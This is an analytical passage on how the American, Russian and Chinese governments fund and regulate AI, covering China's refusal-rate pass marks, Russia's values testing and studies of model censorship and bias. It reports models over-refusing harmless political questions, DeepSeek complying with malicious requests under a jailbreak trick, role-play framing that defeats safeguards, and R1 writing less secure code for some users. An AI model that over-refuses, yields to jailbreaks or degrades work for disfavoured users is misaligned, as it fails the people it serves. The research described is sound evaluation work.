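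Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, federal datasets and robotic laboratories in one platform. Scientists would use it to train foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) for individual sciences, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. He named six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors.

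Although Genesis has been compared to the Manhattan Project, its funding depends on what Congress appropriates. Stalin's special committees for bombs and rockets could take what they needed from any part of the economy. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapons components, and sets the aim of doubling the country's research output. In October the Department of Energy awarded $159 million to 12 projects, about $13 million each, including a computer model of a fusion device and AI that designs enzymes. These brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*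 (2026).

Much of the $5 billion comes out of funding for other science. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies would supply the money, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Joe Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis could not replace the NSF, which had for decades funded the research that led to today's AI.

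In its budget request for 2027, the administration asked to end the Department of Energy's research on atmospheric and environmental systems, except for modelling "aligned with administration priorities". According to the American Institute of Physics, funding for modelling would fall by 76 per cent, and much of the remaining work would focus on AI and Genesis.

Congress has refused many such requests. For 2026 the administration requested $3.9 billion for the NSF and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. For 2027 the administration requested about $4 billion for the NSF and proposed moving $1.2 billion from the Department of Energy's Office of Science to a new office for AI and quantum technology. The House spending bill gave the new office nothing and the Office of Science $1.39 billion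 more than the president had requested, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

The Pentagon was the only one of the five largest research agencies whose research budget would have grown under the 2026 request, by $21 billion to $112.9 billion. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* explains that the total included $37.1 billion in supplementary money, without which the Pentagon's research budget would have fallen too.

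### "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that his government would call AI "super intelligence" and encourage it rather than restrict it (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he ordered federal agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

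Researchers usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but Trump's order applies "Super Intelligence" to everything that American law already calls AI. The order therefore governs public language and does not change research. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that half of the Department of Energy's 12 new projects still had "AI" in their names. One has "AI Advantage" in its title, while the department's description of it refers to training "SI models".

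Soviet computer specialists replaced "memory" with "storage" to avoid being accused of idealism. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, but the governor of California ordered his state's agencies to keep using the term.

Trump's views on the technology itself have varied a little. On 6 November he said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", the phrase Previty (2026) used as a headline. Two weeks later, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said the United States and China would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. On 4 December he said it "might be too super" at times and people had to be "a little bit careful". None of these remarks came with a change in funding.

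### Who chooses the grants

The administration is also changing who awards research money. In May 2025 Trump signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which tells agencies to rely on research that is reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. Most scientists accept these standards but objected that the order puts a political appointee in each agency in charge of alleged violations. An order in August 2025 told appointees to check that grants advance the president's priorities, and made the recommendations of peer reviewers (other scientists who judge a proposal) only advisory.

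In 2026 the White House budget office proposed a regulation that would let political appointees decide which research proposals to fund. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, opposed it. In July Kratsios published a report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, which recommended funding individual scientists instead of "legacy institutions" and relying less on "slow consensus peer review". He complained that the system favours elite universities and fails researchers with bold ideas, according to McKenzie's *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (2026). Agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying out the report's recommendations, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP releases Science* (2026).

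Critics have compared these changes to Lysenkoism, but the administration says it is removing ideology from science. In the May 2025 order, Trump accused Biden's government of adding diversity goals to research, relying on an unlikely worst-case climate scenario, and letting a teachers' union influence advice on reopening schools during the pandemic. Kratsios told Congress that NSF awards would still be based on merit and that the change was needed because too few proposals tried anything groundbreaking.

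The comparison with Lysenko is strongest on who judges research. He gained power after officials had taken over from specialists in judging results, and he too promised quicker benefits than cautious experts would. An appointee who can overrule reviewers might choose bolder projects, as Kratsios hopes, but also has more freedom to reward friends and avoid unwelcome subjects. Publishing the reviewers' scores beside the appointees' choices would let outsiders see which happens more often.

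The comparison with Stalin's Soviet Union is much weaker on theory and punishment. The American government has not required all scientists to teach one approved account of heredity or of anything else in nature. Researchers who lose a federal grant can apply to states, foundations and companies, and the police do not arrest them. Congress can also double the president's proposed budget for a science he dislikes, whereas no Soviet legislature could overrule Stalin this way.

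How officials apply the phrase "aligned with administration priorities" matters most in climate modelling. Every funder chooses which questions to support, but if officials come to apply the phrase to the modellers' answers, climate scientists will be in a position closer to that of Soviet geneticists before 1948.

### Russia's borrowed models

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". His government adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024, aiming for AI to add more than 11 trillion rubles to the economy by 2030. The declared principle is technological sovereignty, meaning Russia should not depend on foreign suppliers for important technology. The state directs most of the effort through companies, above all Sber, a bank it controls, and Yandex, the country's main search engine.

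Tests of Russian models cast doubt on the claim by Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the information policy committee in the lower house of Russia's parliament, that China, the United States and Russia are the three countries in the AI race. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian models and concluded that all except Sber's GigaChat were built on Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. GigaChat's developers admitted taking inspiration from DeepSeek, and it failed some fairly basic tasks.

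A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers who start from scratch set the weights at random. Yandex has openly described starting with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and training them further, which it says took about a tenth of the time, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). A Russian company can adjust the model's language and behaviour this way, but it depends on Alibaba to keep releasing new versions.

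Russia's main obstacles are chips, electricity and capital. Sanctions have barred Nvidia's best chips since 2022. Smugglers and middlemen brought in thousands of servers in 2024 but only dozens in 2026. Russian AI chips are due around 2029–2030, and Chinese manufacturers serve Chinese customers first. Utilities near Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while one xAI site near Memphis already uses 1.3.

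In July 2026 parliament passed a law with separate categories for wholly Russian models and for "national" ones that use open foreign components, as companies were already doing. Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software firm InfoWatch, argues that the law protects a monopoly of Sber and Yandex. She has an interest in the matter because she lobbies for other Russian software companies, but Sber and Yandex are the obvious beneficiaries of a sovereignty policy that few others can afford to follow.

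### How much the states can steer

The largest private budgets dwarf the public programmes, as a few examples show.

| Who pays | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US government (Genesis Mission) | More than $5 billion | Commitments announced in July 2026 |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | $635–665 billion | Projected capital spending in 2026 |
| Chinese state AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Investments over several years from 2025 |
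| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) | Cloud and AI equipment over three years from 2025 |
| All Russian AI companies | $1.5–2.5 billion | AI hardware |

The American and Russian company figures come from bne IntelliNews. The amounts are not strictly comparable, because the four American companies also build warehouses and ordinary data centres, while Genesis mostly pays for research. But even if only a tenth of the companies' spending went to AI, that tenth would be more than ten times the Genesis commitments. In China, Alibaba alone plans to spend six times the amount in the state's AI fund.

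Governments therefore have the most influence over research that companies will not pay for. Particle physics and atmospheric measurements have no commercial market, so a federal cut can close a laboratory in those fields. In commercial AI, the state acts more through permits, electricity, export controls and its own purchases. It may also become a shareholder. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, senior American officials reportedly discussed taking shares in AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that his company might give some up voluntarily.

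Rivalry explains the timing of the programmes well. China issued its 2017 plan two months after AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, the world's top Go player. Trump justified Genesis by citing a race for dominance. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physics. Industrial policy better explains the kinds of AI each state prefers. China backs robots because it has the factories, and Russia adapts other people's models because it lacks chips.

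China, the United States and Russia have very different ideologies, but all three want their own chips, data centres and general-purpose models. This suggests that ideology did not determine which technologies they pursued. It has more effect on the names they use, what they cut, and the social order they expect AI to serve.

### Private worldviews

Private money dominates, so the beliefs of investors and founders may matter more than those of officials. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements either hope that technology will transform humanity or give great weight to its distant future. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that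 these ideas, more than any practical use, explain the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. They consider AGI too vaguely defined to test for safety and would rather engineers built systems for specific purposes.

Personal connections support part of this. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for Ben Goertzel, who published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. DeepMind's early investors included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had both supported groups concerned with superintelligence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's best-known donor, invested about $500 million in Anthropic through his companies.

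These sums mattered when few other investors would pay for such work. They are tiny beside spending in 2026, which comes mainly from companies that expect to sell AI services or fear losing customers to a rival. The argument therefore explains the founding of some laboratories better than it explains the size of today's budgets. Gebru and Torres could reply that the founders chose the goal and later investors followed it.

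Other critics object to the grouping itself. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that an early version resembled a conspiracy theory and left out transhumanism's left-wing tradition. Ozy Brennan wrote in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that linking these movements to eugenics distracts from more important questions about AI. Some people in these movements also want to slow or stop AI development, which fits poorly with the claim that a single ideology drives the race.

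The link to Russian cosmism is weaker still. Goertzel borrowed the name and some of the spirit, but that does not show that Fedorov's ideas led anyone to invest in DeepMind. Chinese companies also pursue AGI, though most of their founders did not come out of these movements. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. They may have copied the goal from American laboratories, in which case the ideas spread through competition, without the worldview behind them. The word "superintelligence" spread to Washington in a similar way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a former leader of the transhumanist movement, made it famous in 2014 with a book about the danger that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, and Trump adopted it because it sounded better than "artificial".

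## Rules on what AI models may say, and what tests of the models find, 2023–2026

Companies pay for most AI development, but a government can decide which chatbots the public may use and which ones its own agencies buy. China, Russia and the United States have all used that power to influence language models' answers about politics.

### China's registration test

In July 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer such services to the Chinese public have had to uphold core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve, which includes patriotism, equality and the rule of law. Their services must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines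 national unity. The measures also ban obscenity, discrimination and other content that many countries restrict.

The first draft, published in April 2023, would have required companies to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, which no developer of a language model can do. The final text requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts research institutes and companies that do not offer their models to the public. These rules therefore do not stop a Chinese laboratory from building a model that ignores core socialist values, as long as it does not offer the model to the public.

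A service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register before it opens. The company tests its own model, or hires a testing firm, and reports to the regulator's provincial office. Officials then put their own questions to the model. In July 2024 the Financial Times cited an employee of a Hangzhou company who said its model had failed the first time without explanation and passed only after months of guessing and adjusting. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

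A company that breaks the rules may receive a warning, an order to correct the fault or an order to suspend its service. Other laws add fines, and since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. The regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 products and removed 960,000 pieces of content in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI.

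### The pass marks

The test comes from a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and built on a document from February 2024. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials use it to judge applications. It lists 31 risks, eight of which concern core socialist values. Companies must write at least 2,000 test questions, with more for each of those eight risks than for the others.

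The standard also covers training data. Before collecting text from a source, a company checks a sample. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful, the company may not use any of the source, including the acceptable text. Otherwise, it can collect the text and filter it afterwards. The rule probably shifts training text towards official sources, because a discussion forum is more likely to fail the check than a state newspaper.

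The company then samples the model's answers in three ways. The last two columns below show an invented model.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to risky questions | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 acceptable (93%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 24 refused (8%) | Fail |

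This model refuses too many harmless questions. The developer could loosen its filter until it refused only 12 of them (4 per cent). But if the looser filter let through five more of the forbidden questions, the model would refuse only 283 of those, two short of the required 285. For the model to pass both tests, the developer has to teach it to tell the two kinds of question apart.

The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, among other subjects. To pass, a model therefore has to give acceptable answers about China and cannot refuse to discuss it.

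The samples are small enough that a model can pass by luck. One that refuses 94 per cent of all forbidden questions, just below the required rate, has slightly more than a one-in-four chance of refusing at least 285 in a random sample of 300. A model can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, so companies add keyword filters and monitor the service after launch.

### Russia's check on "traditional values"

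Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published its first draft of an AI law in March 2026. The draft would have required both sovereign and national models to come entirely from Russian citizens and companies and to use data from Russian sources, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026). Parliament passed a much shorter law on 8 July, and the government published it on 26 July.

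The law covers models with at least a billion parameters, or weights. The developer of a sovereign model must be able to reproduce every stage of the model's development, including the starting weights, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For both sovereign and national models, users' data must stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and the models must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

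Vladimir Putin approved the official policy on these values in a decree of November 2022, *Указ Президента РФ от 09.11.2022 N 809*. The values include patriotism, strong families, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The last is a moral preference rather than a theory of nature, but it would still have been hard to reconcile with the materialism of official Soviet philosophy.

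Companies do not have to seek sovereign or national status for their models, but they have good reasons to. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists financial, property, guarantee and information support as possible benefits. Developers of these models also gain access to state data and may train on publicly available copyrighted works without asking the owners. The government can also restrict some settings to these models, though systems already in use by March 2027 have until September 2032 to comply.

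Officials have changed their minds about who should check the values. In August 2026 the technology site CNews reported an agreement that independent laboratories would do it instead of one appointed organisation. But the ministry's draft rules, which the exiled channel TV Rain found on 30 November, give the job only to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, with federal funding. Developers would have to disclose a model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to the model. The institute would use test questions and reference answers, with other AI models as graders. The rules are due to take effect on 1 March 2027.

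Under the draft, the institute would publish its test questions and update them no more than once a year. Developers could then train a model to answer those particular questions, so a good score would be weak evidence about its other answers. Grading by AI is also difficult, because somebody must first decide what counts as a correct answer about patriotism, for example, and the grading model will then apply that person's judgement thousands of times.

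The main penalty for failing is the loss of these benefits. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties for breaking the law. The radio station Business FM described the check as voluntary and said that passing it opens the way to state contracts. A state-controlled company like Sber may not feel free to refuse the check.

### Why Russia dropped Russian-only data

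The government gave no official reason for dropping the demand for Russian data, but the order of events suggests that it was responding to companies' objections. During the public consultation, which ran from 18 March to 15 April, companies complained that the draft would raise costs, slow new products and push development abroad. They also pointed out that no existing Russian model could meet the criteria, because all of them used foreign components and open datasets, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*. By 21 May a revised version let developers use any available data, as National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. The June bill kept that change and dropped the requirement that only Russian citizens develop the models.

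Under the original rule, no model would have qualified for either of the two privileged categories. Developers would also have been short of text, since only a few per cent of what is on the web is in Russian. A presidential council on civil law separately objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and weakened copyright. Its objections can explain other cuts, such as the articles on liability, but not the change to the rule on data.

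Anna Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, gives a more ideological reading of the March draft in Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values"* (2026). She connects it to a 2014 military doctrine that treated attempts to undermine "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a military threat. She also quotes Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, who said in 2024 that GigaChat and ChatGPT have different understandings of good and evil. Her account explains why the check on values survived every revision, but not why the government gave up the Russian data and a proposed ban on cross-border AI within a few months. If officials thought foreign text was as dangerous as the doctrine implies, they accepted the danger to get working products.

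On 26 November, four months after the law, Putin still described the matter in doctrinal terms. He said that models trained on foreign values would suggest those values to millions of people, and that the issue concerned the sovereignty of "our thinking", Kommersant reported. But most Russian models are derived from Qwen, whose makers had to satisfy the Chinese regulator. The ministry's draft by-laws may partly address this. According to the news agency Prime, they require that the developer of a national model be able to retrain it freely, even if that changes how it works.

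### The American order on "woke AI"

Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should be accurate and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma.

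In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to write the principles into their contracts, obtain basic documents about the model and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Unlike in China, no official body tests the models against a question bank. If a company breaks its contract and does not correct the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the system.

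The government argues that taxpayers should not pay for tools that distort facts to suit a cause. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, as Google's Gemini did in early 2024. Stronger evidence comes from *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), in which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. Respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats agreed about many of them. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted.

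Critics reply that the order itself takes a side. It treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as parts of an ideology, but whether employers discriminate is partly a factual question. A model that accurately summarised hiring experiments might satisfy the first principle and break the second. A company that is unsure what the order forbids has a reason to make its model more cautious than the order requires. Since companies sell much the same model to everyone, private users would then get the cautious answers too.

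Critics have some support in American law on this point. The government can choose what it buys, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government could not use grants to make organisations adopt its views outside the funded programme. Defenders of the order can answer that it applies only to federal purchases, and that a company may comply by disclosing its instructions to the model instead of changing them.

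A neutral rule should apply to faults on both political sides. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. About a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar ones with three competitors. Trump had not yet signed the order, so the episode does not show how agencies apply it. Outsiders would need to see users' complaints and the agencies' responses to find out, and the guidance does not require anyone to publish these.

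### How models differ by country

Buyl and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They asked 17 models, in English and in Chinese, to describe about 4,000 political figures, without mentioning politics or asking for an opinion. They then gave each model its own description, asked how positively it presented the person, and compared the ratings of figures associated with particular causes.

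Chinese and Western models disagreed most about people involved in geopolitical conflicts. The same model also gave different judgements in different languages, rating critics of China less favourably in Chinese. American models disagreed with each other on inclusion and inequality. Having models describe politicians is a strength of the method, because a model trained to decline political questions will still do so. But when a model rates its own text, its bias may also affect the rating.

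The word "reflect" in the title is also stronger than the experiment can support. Differences between models match what we know about their makers, but the experiment does not show what caused them or that anyone intended them. The training text may differ, the staff who rate answers may share local opinions, or a company may be following the law.

Pan and Xu (2026) came closer to separating these causes in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*. They asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers.

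Pan and Xu then compared languages. American models became only slightly more evasive in Chinese, although they learned the language from much the same web as Chinese models. The gap between Chinese and American companies was much larger than the gap between the two languages. This suggests that companies add most of the restraint on purpose, and that censored Chinese text is not the main cause. Without the companies' internal records, the researchers could not tell how much of the restraint came from the registration test and how much from the companies' own caution.

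Models made outside China also avoid some political questions. Urman and Makhortykh found in *The Silence of the LLMs* that Google's Bard often declined to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine would have returned the information. Russia had no law on AI at the time.

Some studies use ready-made political questionnaires, which give weaker evidence. Röttger and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models changed their answers when the researchers reworded a question or stopped forcing them to choose from a list. A model's answers to such a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to how it helps somebody write an essay.

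### What the US government found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It found that they repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

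The centre ran copies of the models on its own computers, so the filters that DeepSeek adds to its app did not affect the results. But an American agency chose which narratives counted as false, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test also covered only one government's narratives, so it cannot show whether American models repeat the American government's.

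The centre later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it was heavily censored in Chinese but answered fairly freely in English, Spanish and Arabic. That pattern would make sense if developers mainly prepare their models for questions in the language the regulator uses. An English-speaking reviewer who tries a few questions may wrongly conclude that such a model has no restrictions.

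### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models without regulating them, by publishing large amounts of its own text online. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for passages that matched state media or articles that officials had scripted. About 1.6 per cent of the documents matched, roughly forty times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.

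The researchers then trained a small open model further on such text, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. This is the strongest part of the study, because they changed only the training text and could compare the model before and after. Commercial models, whose training data are secret, also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. In a comparison of 37 countries, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

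The comparison between countries is weaker evidence, because countries with little press freedom also differ from the rest in other ways. And a small model that has just read a large amount of propaganda may change more than a commercial model would. Pan and Xu found that language mattered less than which company made the model, which seems to conflict with the result from Waight and colleagues. But Pan and Xu mostly measured refusals and errors, whereas Waight and colleagues measured tone. A company can quickly train its model to refuse a question, but the tone of the model's other answers still comes from billions of sentences that nobody chose individually.

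Researchers disagree about whether Russia does this deliberately. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin sites called Pravda about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test and found such claims in only 5 per cent of answers. They thought chatbots mostly cited the network when few other sites had covered the subject. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network was spreading, and it sells data to AI companies, so its figure is probably nearer the worst case than the average.

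### Do content rules make models worse?

China has the strictest content rules of the three countries, and its models are far better than those of the other country that checks models' values. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and developers in many countries, including Russia, build on Chinese models. So strict content rules do not prevent a country from building strong models. They might still slow it down, but comparing countries cannot show whether they do, because Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips.

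When the American centre tested DeepSeek in 2025, the best American model had its largest lead in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks. Programming tasks rarely involve core socialist values, so chips, money and experience are more likely to explain the gap than the rules on what models may say.

Two experiments measured more directly how censorship affects a model's performance. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors. The new version discussed them openly and scored about the same as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a safer R1 that avoided politically sensitive subjects more reliably, and reported that its performance fell by less than 1 per cent. Its defences worked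 almost every time on plain questions but only 40 per cent of the time on disguised ones, such as those framed as role play.

Both results suggest that political restraint is largely separate from a model's other abilities. But each team had an interest in finding little loss, and neither could measure what DeepSeek lost by screening its training data. Measuring that would require training two models from scratch, one on screened text and one on unscreened text. This would be expensive, and the results would be awkward for a Chinese company to publish.

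In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found that irrelevant details in a request could make R1 write less secure code, an effect that ordinary benchmarks miss. Normally, 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote had serious security flaws, but the figure rose to 27 per cent when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had intended the flaws, and suggested that training the model to react negatively to certain words had affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike competes with Chinese security companies, but it published its method, and anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and repeat the test.

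Russia's rules may delay developers more than they reduce the quality of their models. An expert told Business FM that the November drafts could slow Russian developers by creating bureaucratic obstacles. There is no comparable evidence for the American order, which mostly requires paperwork.

### Limits on speech and limits on method

None of the three governments has banned a way of building AI or declared a theory of intelligence false. A Chinese engineer may use any architecture or training method, and the 2023 measures encourage original work on algorithms and chips. In the terms used for Soviet science, the rules impose a doctrine on public language but not on theory.

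A Soviet engineer in the 1950s who wrote "storage" instead of "memory" still built the same computer, but a language model's product is its words, so a rule about words changes what users receive. A Chinese student who asks about 1989, or a foreign historian who uses a Chinese model to summarise documents from that year, gets a worse tool, even if the model matches any other at mathematics.

Two of the rules also affect how developers build models. China's screening of sources affects what a model learns as well as what it outputs. Russia's sovereign category requires a developer to build every stage itself, so the developer cannot start from someone else's parameters, which is the cheapest method available to a Russian company. This requirement serves independence from foreign suppliers more than any view about values, and companies can avoid it by choosing national status.

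Russia's March 2026 draft came closest to prescribing a research method, because nationality would have partly determined which text a favoured model could learn from. Companies objected that nobody could build a competitive model that way, and the government withdrew the requirement within about two months. In 1948, by contrast, Anton Zhebrak warned that banning genetics would damage Soviet agriculture, and the ban still followed within weeks.
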